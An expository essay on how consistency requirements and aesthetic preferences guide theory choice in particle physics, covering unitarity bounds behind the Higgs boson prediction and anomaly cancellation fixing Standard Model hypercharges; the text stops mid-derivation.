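# Mathematical consistency and aesthetic preference as guides in theoretical physics

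## Physical theories, consistency and beauty: the basic terms

Theoretical physicists often have to decide which theories to develop before any experiment can distinguish between them, so they rely partly on criteria that do not come from measurement. One is consistency. For example, the probabilities a theory gives for all the possible outcomes of a process should add up to one, a requirement called unitarity. Another is beauty, as when a physicist prefers a theory because it is simple or symmetric. Both criteria have shaped particle physics, the study of the smallest constituents of matter and the forces between them, and physicists and philosophers disagree about how much to trust either.

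### What a quantum field theory computes

Most of the theories in dispute are quantum field theories. A quantum field theory combines quantum mechanics with special relativity and describes particles as excitations of fields that fill space. An electron is an excitation of the electron field, and a photon (a particle of light) is an excitation of the electromagnetic field. Physicists want such a theory to give a number that they can compare with the count in a detector.

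Take an electron that meets a positron, its antiparticle. The two annihilate, and out come a muon, which is a heavier relative of the electron, and an antimuon. *Introduction to Collider Physics* (2010) calls this the "hello world" example of its subject, and Kumerički (2016), in *Feynman Diagrams for Beginners*, carries the calculation through by hand. In quantum electrodynamics, the quantum field theory of light and charged particles, the electron and positron turn into a photon and the photon turns into the muon pair. A Feynman diagram is a drawing of that sequence, and fixed rules convert each part of the drawing into a factor in a formula. There are two points, or vertices, where the photon meets charged particles, and each contributes a factor of *e*, the electron's charge. The photon's line contributes 1/*s*, where *s* is the square of the total energy in a head-on collision of equal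 beams. Multiplying these gives the amplitude:

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{e^2}{s}\times(\text{a factor for the particles' spins and directions})$$

An amplitude is a complex number and not yet a probability. Its squared magnitude is proportional to the probability of the outcome. Kumerički averages over the spins, which many experiments do not control, and at energies far above the particles' masses his result comes to

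$$\frac{d\sigma}{d\Omega} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4s}\,(1+\cos^2\theta)$$

Here θ is the angle between the incoming electron and the outgoing muon, and α, about 1/137, measures the strength of electromagnetism. The left-hand side is a cross section, the effective target area that one particle presents to the other, for muons that leave in a given direction. Adding up all directions gives 4πα²/3*s*, which is about 10⁻³³ square centimetres at a total energy of 10 GeV, roughly ten times the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Kumerički points out that a physicist could have guessed most of the formula. The two vertices determine the α², and the units determine the dependence on energy, so only the angular part really tests the theory.

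Squared amplitudes must behave as probabilities, so they must sum to one over all possible outcomes, including the one in which the particles miss each other. If they don't, they can't be interpreted as probabilities, and the theory no longer makes predictions.

The single-photon diagram is the leading term in a series. In one of the next diagrams, the photon briefly turns into an electron-positron pair, which annihilates back into a photon before the muons appear. The pair forms a closed loop in the diagram. Conservation laws fix the pair's total energy and momentum but not how the two particles share them, so the physicist has to integrate over every possible share, up to infinite momentum. The loop adds two vertices and therefore a factor of α, which suggests a correction of under one per cent, but the integral, taken literally, is infinite.

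Physicists usually start by stopping the integral at some high energy, called the cutoff. The answer then depends on the cutoff, and they have to absorb that dependence into quantities they can measure, such as the electron's charge. Loops have measurable effects. Without them, quantum electrodynamics gives the strength of the electron's magnetism, in suitable units, as exactly 2, but the measured value is about 0.1 per cent larger. Loop calculations account for the excess, and Quevedo and Schachner (2024), in *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model*, put the agreement between theory and experiment at one part in a trillion.

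A cutoff can also have a physical meaning, as the energy above which a theory is unreliable. In 1934 Enrico Fermi described beta decay, a form of radioactivity, as four particles meeting at a point. His theory is very accurate at low energies but fails at higher ones, and physicists now treat it as an approximation to a process in which the particles exchange a much heavier one. Similarly, Quevedo and Schachner treat quantum calculations with gravity as reliable well below about 10¹⁸ GeV, some fourteen powers of ten above the collision energies at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. Physicists call theories used in this way effective field theories. They include every interaction that their symmetries allow and are meant to be valid only below a stated cutoff.

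### Gauge symmetry and the Standard Model

The field that describes the photon has four components at each point, one for time and three for space, but a real photon has only two polarizations. Gauge symmetry removes the surplus. One can shift the phase of the electron field by a different amount at every point in space and time, adjust the photon field to compensate, and get another description of the same physical situation. Quevedo and Schachner call gauge invariance "only a redundancy", and it does resemble the freedom to choose where a map's grid lines go. The redundancy is indispensable, though, because it removes photons polarized along the time direction, which would otherwise enter the calculations with negative probability. An anomaly occurs when quantum effects break a symmetry of the classical theory. If a gauge symmetry has an anomaly that does not cancel, the theory is inconsistent.

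The Standard Model is the tested quantum field theory of the known particles and of all known forces except gravity. Its gauge group, the group of its gauge symmetries, is SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1). U(1) is a phase shift much like the one in electromagnetism. SU(2) mixes particles in pairs, such as the electron and its neutrino, and SU(3) mixes the three "colours" that every quark comes in. The force carriers associated with SU(3) are the eight gluons of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Those associated with SU(2) and U(1) together are the photon and the W⁺, W⁻ and Z, the heavy carriers of the weak force, which causes beta decay.

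The matter particles are six quarks and six leptons (the electron, the muon, the tau and a neutrino for each), and they fall into three families. The first family is enough to build ordinary matter, and the other two repeat the pattern at higher masses. SU(2) acts only on the left-handed versions of these particles. This asymmetry could produce gauge anomalies, which cancel only because certain sums over the particles' charges equal zero. The remaining particle is the Higgs boson, which experimenters found in 2012. Its field gives the W, the Z and the charged matter particles their masses.

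The gauge group does not determine those masses or the strengths of the forces. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) counts at least 18 numbers that physicists have to measure and put into the theory, and nine more when they allow for neutrino masses. Other ways of counting give different totals.

### Four meanings of "consistency"

The physicist James Wells holds that consistency is the only non-negotiable attribute of a theory. His *Effective Field Theories and the Role of Consistency in Theory Choice* (2012) divides it into observational and mathematical consistency. Two categories are probably too few, because theories can be mathematically inconsistent in quite different ways.

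In its narrowest sense, consistency means freedom from logical contradiction. Wells mentions theories with "ghosts", field components that lead to negative probabilities. Such a theory contradicts itself because it treats its squared amplitudes as probabilities but produces values that probabilities cannot have. Physicists can reject it without an experiment, although the ghosts may be hard to find.

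A theory with no known contradiction may still be mathematically ill-defined, meaning that it fails to define the quantities it is supposed to yield, as with the infinite loop integrals. Physicists nevertheless computed with quantum electrodynamics for decades, to extraordinary accuracy, without a proof that the full theory exists as a mathematical object. Sometimes they cannot determine whether a theory is sound. Wells gives an example from supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that pairs every known particle with a partner of a different spin. Some supersymmetric theories might have a runaway instability, but nobody can calculate whether they do.

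A theory can also clash with other theories that physicists accept. Newton's theory of gravity and special relativity are each free of contradiction, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in an interview for Science Friday's *In Physics, Beauty May Be Overrated* (2018), credits this clash, more than any love of beauty, with leading Einstein to general relativity. But a clash does not show which side is wrong. Lord Kelvin argued that Darwin must be wrong because the sun could not have burned for long enough, but Kelvin did not know about nuclear fusion. Wells, who tells the story, classes it as a matter of observational consistency. It fits better here, since Kelvin calculated the sun's age from the physics of his day rather than measuring it.

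The remaining term, agreement with data, is less simple than it looks because experiments can be wrong. Quevedo and Schachner recall that when the theory that first described the left-handedness of the weak force was proposed, it contradicted four experiments, all of which turned out to be wrong.

A requirement is a consistency constraint if any theory that violates it contradicts either itself or a well-tested principle it assumes. This covers logical consistency and much of what agreement with accepted theories requires. It excludes agreement with data, which experiments test, and includes well-definedness only where its absence leads to a contradiction. A requirement is a binding constraint if someone can show from stated premises that it rules out a theory, regardless of anyone's taste. A physicist who gives up special relativity is therefore not bound by constraints that rest on it,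 but must explain why relativity has passed its tests.

### The vocabulary of beauty

To have an aesthetic preference is to favour a theory because it is simple, symmetric, elegant or otherwise pleasing, when a theory without that quality would also work. Branahl (2024), in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics*, reviews the usual terms and warns that authors define them differently. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) adds that there is no clear way to measure elegance, beauty or simplicity. The definitions below are therefore rough.

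Simplicity means few assumptions, few kinds of object or few adjustable numbers, and a theory can do well on one of these and badly on another. Branahl distinguishes preferring the simpler of two theories that explain the same facts from wishing for a theory simpler than any now available. Hossenfelder accepts the preference as good scientific procedure but sees no rationale for the wish. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum theory, told theorists to put beauty above simplicity where the two conflict, so even the link between them is open to dispute.

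A system has a symmetry, in the exact sense, if some transformation leaves it unchanged. The aesthetic preference is for theories with more symmetry, such as those with a single larger group in place of the Standard Model's three symmetry groups. This preference is easy to confuse with the consistency requirement that a theory with a gauge symmetry must keep it intact.

Hossenfelder describes elegance as what physicists admire when a simple assumption has surprising consequences, as when black holes and gravitational waves follow from general relativity. Branahl treats elegance as subjective because surprise depends on the observer.

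Inevitability is the sense that nothing in a theory could be different. Steven Weinberg, one of the architects of the Standard Model, compared it to hearing a piece of music in which one would not change a note. Branahl objects that the comparison understates how constrained the physics is. A composer could alter a theme and still have a sonata, but altering the Standard Model's equations makes the theory internally inconsistent. In his view, the pleasure merely accompanies that fact.

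Naturalness is the requirement that a theory's parameters not depend on delicate cancellation between unrelated contributions. Hossenfelder defines it more loosely, as the requirement that a theory contain no numbers much larger or smaller than one. Whether naturalness is an aesthetic criterion is disputed.

Because these terms are so loose, judgments of the same theory can seem to contradict each other. Stephen Hawking, whom Branahl quotes, called the Standard Model "ugly and ad hoc", while *A Long View of Particle Physics* (2012) describes its core of gauge symmetry as close to perfection. These judgments are less opposed than they seem, because Hawking was complaining about two dozen unexplained numbers and an apparently arbitrary grouping of particles, and *A Long View of Particle Physics* also treats the theory's many parts as a shortcoming.

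### Choosing theories with few new data

The physicists who built the Standard Model worked alongside a steady run of discoveries, but those trying to go beyond it have had much less evidence to guide them. Wells wrote in 2012 that no discovery since the charm quark in the mid-1970s had put physicists on a clear path past the Standard Model, and in 2024 Branahl still reported decades of null results. Some findings do show that the model is missing something. In 1998 physicists established that neutrinos change from one type into another, which requires them to have masses that the original Standard Model did not give them, and the rotation of galaxies points to dark matter that no known particle explains. However, these findings are compatible with a great many proposals. New machines also take a long time to arrive. The Large Hadron Collider took more than 25 years to conceive and build.

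Even perfect agreement with existing data would not single out one theory. If an interaction too weak for any experiment so far to detect were added to the Standard Model, the resulting theory would fit the data equally well. *Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism* (2018) states that infinitely many theories fit all known observations. Its list of the criteria physicists then use to choose among them omits consistency but includes simplicity, testability, naturalness and calculability. Nobody has proved that any of the listed criteria is logically necessary in a true theory.

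Physicists are rarely impartial in choosing among such guides. Wells describes researchers as attorneys for their own theories. Those who work close to experiment stress falsifiability, the possibility that a test could refute a theory, while string theorists, who model particles as tiny vibrating strings, stress unification and mathematical consistency. An appeal to consistency can therefore be as partisan as one to elegance, and the question is which non-empirical guides deserve trust regardless of who invokes them. One view is that consistency is a good guide and beauty a bad one, because a contradiction in a theory is there whoever examines it, while ideals of beauty change and have lately led physicists towards particles that experiments did not find. The rival view is that the two cannot be separated, because taste influences which principles physicists refuse to give up, and because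 some of what they call beautiful, especially inevitability, is actually consistency.

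## Unitarity and the prediction of the Higgs boson

The Higgs boson is the standard example of a particle that physicists expected because of a consistency requirement. Hossenfelder uses this example in Erraticus' *In Physics, Beauty Doesn't Equal Truth*, writing that without the Higgs boson, calculations return "probabilities larger than 1". The calculation supports a weaker conclusion than that phrase suggests, but that conclusion was still a strong reason to build the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

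### How unitarity limits an amplitude

The requirement that probabilities add up to one limits the amplitude for a collision of two particles. Logan (2022) derives this limit from ordinary quantum mechanics in *Lectures on perturbative unitarity and decoupling in Higgs physics*. She splits the wave describing the colliding pair into partial waves, one for each value ℓ of the pair's angular momentum. In each partial wave, one spherical wave travels inward and another travels outward. The collision can change only the outward wave, which it multiplies by a complex number *S*ℓ. The magnitude of *S*ℓ cannot exceed one, because the outward wave cannot carry more probability than the inward wave.

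The partial-wave amplitude *a*ℓ is (*S*ℓ − 1)/2*i*, and at energies far above the particles' masses the full amplitude is a weighted sum of these:

$$\mathcal{M} = 16\pi\sum_{\ell}(2\ell+1)\,a_\ell\,P_\ell(\cos\theta)$$

The *P*ℓ are fixed functions of the scattering angle θ. Because |*S*ℓ| is at most 1, each *a*ℓ must lie in a disc of radius 1/2 in the complex plane, centred on *i*/2. The magnitude of *a*ℓ therefore cannot exceed 1, and its real part must lie between −1/2 and 1/2.

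### Fermi's theory and the W boson

Fermi's theory of beta decay breaks this limit at high energies. The strength of the interaction in that theory is a constant, *G*F, which physicists know from the decay of the muon to be about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻². An amplitude for two particles turning into two others has no units, so something must multiply *G*F by the square of an energy, and at high energies that can only be the square of the collision energy, *s*. For a muon neutrino that strikes an electron and produces a muon and an electron neutrino, the lowest partial wave comes to

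$$a_0 = \frac{G_F\,s}{2\sqrt{2}\,\pi}$$

This reaches 1/2 at a total energy of about 620 GeV. In 1972, long before any accelerator could reach such energies, T. D. Lee wrote in *Physics Today* that there were "irrefutable reasons" to expect major changes in Fermi's theory.

Physicists proposed adding a heavy particle, the W boson, that passes between the other four. Its line in a Feynman diagram contributes a factor 1/(*q*² − *M*W²), where *M*W is the W's mass, about 80 GeV, and *q* is the energy and momentum it carries. At low energies *q*² is negligible and the factor is constant, which reproduces Fermi's theory. At high energies the factor shrinks, so the partial wave rises only with the logarithm of the energy, too slowly to matter in any accelerator.

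But the W boson, unlike the photon, has mass, so it can also be polarized along its direction of motion. Physicists call this polarization longitudinal. The numbers that describe it grow in proportion to *E*/*M*W, where *E* is the W's energy, so every longitudinal W in a process tends to make the amplitude grow. *The Anatomy of Electro-Weak Symmetry Breaking. I* gives the example of a neutrino and an antineutrino that turn into two W bosons. When theorists put the W's mass in by hand, that amplitude grew too fast, and they needed another particle, the Z boson, to cancel the growth.

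### Scattering W bosons off each other

The growth is worst when all four particles are longitudinal W bosons. Logan works through the scattering of a W⁺ off a W⁻. In one diagram all four bosons meet at a point, and their polarizations give an amplitude proportional to *E*⁴/*M*W⁴. In four more diagrams, the W bosons exchange a photon or a Z, and each of these also grows as *E*⁴. When Logan adds the five diagrams, the *E*⁴ terms cancel because the gauge symmetry relates the strength of the four-boson vertex to those of the three-boson vertices. If one of those strengths were slightly different, the *E*⁴ growth would return.

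A slower growth remains:

$$\mathcal{M} \simeq \frac{s+t}{v^2}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sqrt{2}\,G_F}} \approx 246\ \text{GeV}$$

Here *t* is a negative quantity that depends on the scattering angle and is similar in size to *s*. In the Standard Model, *v* is the value of the Higgs field in empty space, but physicists can calculate it from *G*F, so they knew it decades before they found a Higgs boson.

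Two W bosons can also turn into two Z bosons. The amplitude is largest for a particular quantum combination of W pairs and Z pairs, for which Chanowitz (2004), in *The No-Higgs Signal*, gives

$$a_0 = \frac{s}{16\pi v^2}$$

The real part reaches 1/2 when *s* = 8π*v*², at a total energy of about 1.2 TeV (1,200 GeV). So a theory with the W, the Z and the photon, but no Higgs boson or substitute for it, has the same problem as Fermi's theory, at twice the energy.

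If there is a Higgs boson of mass *m*h, the W bosons can exchange it too. Logan calculates what the diagrams for this contribute, and her result can be rearranged as

$$-\frac{s+t}{v^2}\;-\;\frac{m_h^2}{v^2}\left(\frac{s}{s-m_h^2}+\frac{t}{t-m_h^2}\right)$$

The first term cancels the remaining growth exactly, because in the Standard Model the Higgs boson's coupling to the W follows from the W's mass. At energies well above *m*h, both fractions in the second term approach one, leaving a constant proportional to *m*h².

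### The bound on the Higgs mass

That constant must also respect the limit, so the Higgs boson cannot be arbitrarily heavy. The best-known calculation is by Benjamin Lee, Quigg and Thacker (1977), in *The Strength of Weak Interactions at Very High Energies* and, at greater length, in *Weak Interactions at Very High Energies*. *Upper bounds on the values of masses in unified gauge theories* (1973) had already used the same method, deriving limits on the masses of undiscovered particles from partial waves.

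One can get a bound from W pairs alone, but a stricter one comes from treating W pairs, Z pairs and pairs of Higgs bosons together. Logan arranges the amplitudes for every such pair to turn into every other in a matrix and takes its largest eigenvalue, which gives

$$|a_0| = \frac{3\,m_h^2}{16\pi v^2}$$

Lee and his colleagues required |*a*₀| to be at most 1, which puts the Higgs mass below about 1 TeV. Logan prefers to require that the real part be at most 1/2, which lowers the bound to 712 GeV. She calls the choice "largely a matter of taste", and suggests that the looser version suits someone deciding how large a collider to build. Published figures differ mainly because physicists choose different conditions and different sets of particles:

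| Limit on | Particles considered | Condition on *a*₀ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision energy, no Higgs boson | W pairs | real part at most 1/2 | 1.8 TeV |
| Collision energy, no Higgs boson | W and Z pairs | real part at most 1/2 | 1.2 TeV |
| Collision energy, no Higgs boson | W and Z pairs | magnitude at most 1 | 1.8 TeV |
| Higgs mass | W pairs | real part at most 1/2 | 870 GeV |
| Higgs mass | W, Z and Higgs pairs | real part at most 1/2 | 712 GeV |
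| Higgs mass | W, Z and Higgs pairs | magnitude at most 1 | 1 TeV |

Taste affects the choice of standard, but that choice changes the limit by less than a factor of two and does not affect whether a limit exists. For the observed Higgs boson, with a mass of 125 GeV, the formula gives an *a*₀ of about 0.015, which satisfies all of these standards.

### What a "probability above one" means

All these calculations use only the simplest diagrams, those without loops, which give a real number for *a*₀. The disc of allowed values touches the real axis only at zero, so strictly speaking any nonzero result violates unitarity, even if it is a good approximation. This is unimportant when *a*₀ is small, because the missing imaginary part is then only about *a*₀² and the loop diagrams supply it. When *a*₀ reaches the limit of 1/2, the missing part is as large as the part already calculated, so a violation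 of the limit means that the series of diagrams no longer gives a usable approximation.

Logan therefore insists on the word "perturbative", which refers to calculating a series term by term. The exact amplitude of a complete theory obeys unitarity whatever its parameters are. If the leading term violates it, either the theory is incomplete, with a particle missing, or the omitted terms are large, which means that the particles interact strongly.

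The second possibility occurs in nature. Pions are light particles made of quarks, and at low energies they scatter according to formulas of the same form, with a constant about 2,700 times smaller in place of *v*. Scaled down by that factor, the 1.2 TeV limit becomes roughly 450 MeV. Experiments passed that energy long ago, and the theory of the strong force still holds there. Pions scatter strongly and form short-lived particles such as the ρ meson, at about 770 MeV. Chanowitz used pion data to model what W bosons might do without a light Higgs boson, and in the versions he considered, the counterpart of the ρ had a mass between about 1.8 and 4 TeV.

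In *Beyond the Standard Model in Many Directions*, Quigg calls the bound on the Higgs mass a "conditional upper bound", because a heavier Higgs boson would make the W, the Z and the Higgs boson interact strongly at about 1 TeV without contradicting quantum mechanics. *Search for Standard Higgs Boson at Supercolliders* makes the same point about strong interactions, but gives some independent support for the bound from lattice calculations, which also put it near 700 GeV. These calculations replace space and time with a grid and do not rely on a series of Feynman diagrams.

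Unitarity is a consistency constraint, but the limits of about 1 TeV only mark where a theory can no longer be both complete and weakly interacting. A physicist can respond by giving up either property.

### What physicists could predict

From quantum mechanics, special relativity, and the observed masses and gauge couplings of the W and Z bosons, physicists could conclude that something new had to appear at or below one or two TeV. It could be a particle that cancels the growth or a strong force among the W and Z bosons. The argument did not require this to be a single Higgs boson, and Hossenfelder grants that "it could have been something else". *Strong WW interactions at the LHC* went further, maintaining that there was no fundamental reason for a Higgs boson to exist, but that unitarity still required new physics below about 1 TeV.

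Theorists worked out many alternatives to a single Higgs boson. Two or more Higgs bosons can share the cancellation. Logan shows that in the simplest models of this kind, the cancellation works if the squares of their couplings to the W, in units of the Standard Model coupling, add up to one. Chanowitz describes theories with a fifth dimension and no Higgs boson, in which heavier copies of the photon, W and Z cancel the growth. These theories are valid only up to a cutoff energy, but this can be tens of TeV. In technicolor, a new force modelled on the strong force gives the W and Z their masses, and W scattering becomes strong.

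The unitarity argument also constrained the mass only loosely. The limit in Fermi's theory was about 620 GeV, but the W boson has a mass of 80 GeV. The Higgs boson, at 125 GeV, is also far below the limit of about 1.2 TeV that applies without it. A unitarity limit is an upper bound, and a new particle's mass can be far below it when the forces involved are weak. Why the Higgs boson is so light became a separate dispute, about naturalness.

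### The order in which the arguments came

In 1964, Robert Brout and François Englert, Peter Higgs, and Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble published papers on how force carriers could have mass in a gauge theory. Gauge symmetry seemed to require massless force carriers, and a theorem of Jeffrey Goldstone's seemed to show that breaking a symmetry in the way they wanted would produce unwanted massless particles. They showed that in a gauge theory the two difficulties can remove each other, leaving massive force carriers. They were not trying to solve the problem of W bosons scattering too strongly. Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam applied the idea to the weak force a few years later, and in 1971 Gerard 't Hooft proved that such theories are renormalizable.

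Theorists only then reversed the argument, starting from unitarity and asking which theories of massive force carriers satisfy it. Llewellyn Smith (1973), in *High energy behaviour and gauge symmetry*, found that in a wide class of theories the unitarity limits lead to the structure of a gauge theory, that the theory needs scalar fields (fields whose particles have no spin), and that in simple cases only a theory of the Higgs type works. Cornwall, Levin and Tiktopoulos (1974), in *Derivation of Gauge Invariance from High-Energy Unitarity Bounds on the s Matrix*, searched systematically for all renormalizable theories of heavy force carriers. They imposed a condition they called tree unitarity, which requires that at high energies the loop-free amplitude for a process with *N* particles, incoming and outgoing, grow no faster than *E*⁴⁻ᴺ. For two particles scattering into two, *N* is 4, so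 the amplitude must not grow at all, apart from logarithms. This rules out both the *E*⁴ and the *E*² growth in W scattering.

These results come much closer to predicting a Higgs boson than the 1.2 TeV limit does. A later paper, *Massive Vector Mesons and Gauge Theory*, claims to prove a conjecture of Cornwall and his colleagues, and finds that a consistent theory needs at least one additional particle, in the simplest case a scalar. But these conclusions require a stronger premise than the limit does, that the loop-free diagrams remain well behaved at all energies. Technicolor and the five-dimensional theories do not satisfy this premise, so the conclusions do not apply to them. A theorist who wants a weakly interacting theory with no cutoff is nearly forced to accept something like the Higgs boson, but unitarity alone does not require such a theory.

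### The no-lose argument and the discovery

The weaker conclusion was the useful one for accelerator designers. At the LHC, quarks inside the colliding protons can emit W bosons, which may then scatter off each other. Chanowitz argued that this gave the LHC a "no-lose" capability. If W bosons scattered strongly, physicists would learn that whatever gives the W and Z their masses interacts strongly and lies above 1 TeV. If experimenters could establish that strong scattering was absent, the responsible particles had to be lighter than 1 TeV, and physicists should search harder there. Most searches for new particles offer no such guarantee, because a particle that isn't found at one energy may be heavier.

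*Collider Physics within the Standard Model* (2013) calls the guarantee of a Higgs boson or new physics at a few TeV an "important theorem". That description fits the claim that something must appear, but the energy is less certain. *Complementarity of Resonant and Nonresonant Strong WW Scattering at the LHC* puts the limit at about 2 TeV and treats it as a rough estimate. If the lightest new particles were a few times heavier, the LHC could not observe them directly, and strong W scattering would be the only sign of them. The no-lose argument therefore depended partly on whether the detectors could identify this scattering, which would have been difficult. Chanowitz expected it to require at least 150 inverse femtobarns of data (a measure of the number of collisions), slightly more than each of the LHC's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, collected between 2015 and 2018. He also warned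 that realistic simulations were at an early stage.

*Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (Mättig and Stöltzner, 2018) traces how experiments narrowed the search for the Higgs boson. An earlier collider at CERN had excluded a Standard Model Higgs boson below 114.4 GeV, and precise measurements of the W and Z bosons indirectly indicated a mass below 157 GeV, if the Standard Model was right. On 13 December 2011, ATLAS and CMS reported an excess of events near 126 GeV. In July 2012, each announced a signal of five standard deviations, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery.

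Mättig and Stöltzner also surveyed LHC physicists in the autumn of 2011 and found them rather undecided about whether the Standard Model Higgs boson would be found. Some physicists had long disliked the mechanism as ad hoc, because it introduced a new kind of field solely to generate mass and could not predict the masses of quarks and leptons. This largely aesthetic complaint counted against the proposal that experiment later supported. Physicists with these doubts could still fully accept the unitarity argument, since they could be certain that something would appear near 1 TeV but favor technicolor.

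### Measuring the cancellation

Finding a Higgs boson did not establish that it fully cancels the growth of the W scattering amplitude with energy. *Partially Strong WW Scattering* (2008) considers a light Higgs boson that couples to the W more weakly than in the Standard Model. It would cancel only part of the growth, and W scattering would become strong at higher energies, until heavier Higgs bosons or other new physics stopped the growth. If the ratio κ of the actual coupling to its Standard Model value is the same for the W and the Z, a fraction 1 − κ² of the growth remains.

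The latest measured couplings are close to the values that give complete cancellation. ATLAS, in *Combination of Higgs boson measurements at √s = 13 TeV* (2026), measures a common κ for the W and Z of 1.002, with an uncertainty of just under 3 per cent. When ATLAS fits the two separately, under somewhat different assumptions, it gets 1.00 ± 0.04 for the W and 0.98 ± 0.05 for the Z. CMS, in *Combined measurements and interpretations of Higgs boson production and decay* (2026), finds slightly higher values, 1.05 for the W and 1.07 for the Z, each with an uncertainty of about 0.06. If the Standard Model is right, CMS should get a set of couplings at least this far from the predictions 12 per cent of the time, so the excess is not statistically significant. All of these figures assume that the Higgs boson has no decays beyond those in the Standard Model. *Measurements of the Higgs boson production,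 fiducial and differential cross-sections* (2026) adds newer ATLAS collisions at 13.6 TeV and also finds agreement with the Standard Model.

A 3 per cent measurement still allows κ to differ slightly from one. If the true κ were 0.95, two standard deviations below the common ATLAS value, about a tenth of the growth would remain, and *a*₀ would reach 1/2 near 4 TeV instead of 1.2 TeV. If a single heavier Higgs boson of the kind Logan considers made up the difference, its mass would be below about 2.8 TeV according to her formula. A κ above one would be harder to explain, because it cannot exceed one in models that add only Higgs fields of the ordinary type, however many they add.

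The sign of the coupling also matters. When two W bosons turn into two Z bosons, the Higgs contribution is proportional to the product of the W and Z couplings, so a Z coupling of the right size but the wrong sign would double the growth. The rates of most processes depend only on the square of the coupling, and the CMS combination cannot exclude a negative Z coupling at the 95 per cent level. ATLAS fits only positive values, on the grounds that other measurements have excluded negative ones.

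According to *Higgs CP studies and other Higgs properties at ATLAS and CMS* (2026), ATLAS has also begun to measure the Higgs boson's couplings to longitudinal and transverse bosons separately. The cancellation depends on the longitudinal coupling, but these measurements come from the production and decay of the Higgs boson, while the cancellation concerns W bosons that collide at far higher energies. Chanowitz argued before the discovery that physicists should measure W scattering in the TeV region even if they found a light Higgs boson, because the absence of strong scattering there is a central prediction of the theory.

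## Anomaly cancellation and the charges and gauge groups it fixes

The unitarity argument gave physicists an energy by which something new had to appear, but little guidance about what it would be. Anomaly cancellation is more specific. The required sums over the particles' charges take only a page of fractions to check, and they nearly determine the charges within a single generation, or family, of matter particles.

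### How a triangle diagram breaks a gauge symmetry

Quarks and leptons are fermions with spin 1/2, and most come in left-handed and right-handed versions. Classically, a theory with only a photon and one left-handed fermion of charge *q* has a gauge symmetry, with a phase shift α that can differ from point to point.

The trouble comes from a loop diagram in the shape of a triangle. The fermion runs around the three sides and a photon attaches at each corner. Each corner contributes a factor of *q*, so the diagram is proportional to *q*³. The loop integral is infinite, as usual. One standard method of taming it is to subtract the same loop with an extremely heavy copy of the particle in it. But a mass of this kind joins a left-handed fermion to a right-handed one with the same charge, and this theory has no right-handed fermion, so the heavy copy breaks the symmetry. No other method preserves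 it either. The Cambridge lecture notes *Anomalies* give the effect of a gauge transformation as

$$Z \;\to\; Z\,\exp\left(\frac{i e^3 q^3}{32\pi^2}\int d^4x\;\alpha\,F_{\mu\nu}{}^{\star}F^{\mu\nu}\right)$$

Here *Z* is the sum over everything the fermion can do in a given photon field, and the expression in *F* is proportional to **E**·**B**, the product of the electric and magnetic fields. The extra factor depends on α, so two descriptions of what should be the same physical situation give different answers. Without the symmetry, the photons polarized along the time direction return and again produce negative probabilities.

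Left-handed and right-handed fermions contribute to the anomaly with opposite signs. In quantum electrodynamics, the left-handed and right-handed electron have the same charge, so their triangle diagrams cancel. The weak force lacks this left-right cancellation because SU(2) acts only on left-handed particles.

The triangle also has a measurable effect. If one of its corners belongs to an ordinary symmetry rather than a gauge symmetry, the failure leaves the theory consistent and only means that some quantity is not conserved. The neutral pion decays into two photons in about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds through this effect. Stephen Adler, John Bell and Roman Jackiw discovered anomalies in 1969 while trying to explain that decay.

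### The sums for one generation

The most important charge here is hypercharge, the charge associated with the U(1) in the Standard Model's gauge group. A particle's electric charge is its hypercharge plus 1/2 if it is the upper member of an SU(2) pair, called a doublet, or minus 1/2 if it is the lower member. If SU(2) does not act on the particle, the two charges are equal.

| Field | Number of copies | Hypercharge | Electric charge |
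|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handed quarks, *Q* | 6 (two quarks, three colours) | 1/6 | 2/3 and −1/3 |
| Right-handed up quark, *u* | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Right-handed down quark, *d* | 3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Left-handed leptons, *L* | 2 (neutrino, electron) | −1/2 | 0 and −1 |
| Right-handed electron, *e* | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Different force carriers can attach at the three corners. Triangles with a single gluon, or with a single SU(2) boson, vanish because the effects on the different colours, or on the two members of a pair, add up to zero. The triangle with three gluons cancels because the strong force treats left and right alike, and the one with three SU(2) bosons vanishes for any set of particles. That leaves four kinds, each with at least one U(1) boson. In the last of them, the other two corners belong to gravity:

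$$\begin{aligned}
\text{two gluons:}\quad & 2Y_Q-Y_u-Y_d=\tfrac13-\tfrac23+\tfrac13=0\\[4pt]
\text{two SU(2) bosons:}\quad & 3Y_Q+Y_L=\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0\\[4pt]
\text{three U(1) bosons:}\quad & 6Y_Q^3+2Y_L^3-3Y_u^3-3Y_d^3-Y_e^3\\
&=\tfrac1{36}-\tfrac14-\tfrac89+\tfrac19+1=0\\[4pt]
\text{gravity:}\quad & 6Y_Q+2Y_L-3Y_u-3Y_d-Y_e\\
&=1-1-2+1+1=0
\end{aligned}$$

*Anomalies* derives the gravitational condition for quantum fields on a fixed, curved spacetime, so the condition does not require a quantum theory of gravity. Gravity couples to everything in the same way, so the condition is linear in hypercharge. It is in general independent of the cubic condition. Four left-handed fermions with charges 1, 12, −9 and −10 satisfy the cubic condition, since 1 + 1,728 = 729 + 1,000, but their charges add up to −6, so they cannot be coupled consistently to gravity.

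In the second condition the quarks contribute 1/2 and the leptons −1/2, so a Standard Model with only quarks or only leptons would be inconsistent. Quevedo and Schachner point out that nobody assumed this at the start, because physicists discovered anomalies late in the theory's development.

### Solving for the charges

Now suppose that the five hypercharges are unknown. The first two conditions give *Y*L = −3*Y*Q and *Y*u + *Y*d = 2*Y*Q. Putting these into the gravitational condition gives *Y*e = −6*Y*Q. The only thing still undetermined, apart from *Y*Q itself, is how the two right-handed quarks differ, so write *Y*u = *Y*Q + *y* and *Y*d = *Y*Q − *y*. The cubic condition then becomes

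$$18\,Y_Q\,(9Y_Q^2-y^2)=0$$

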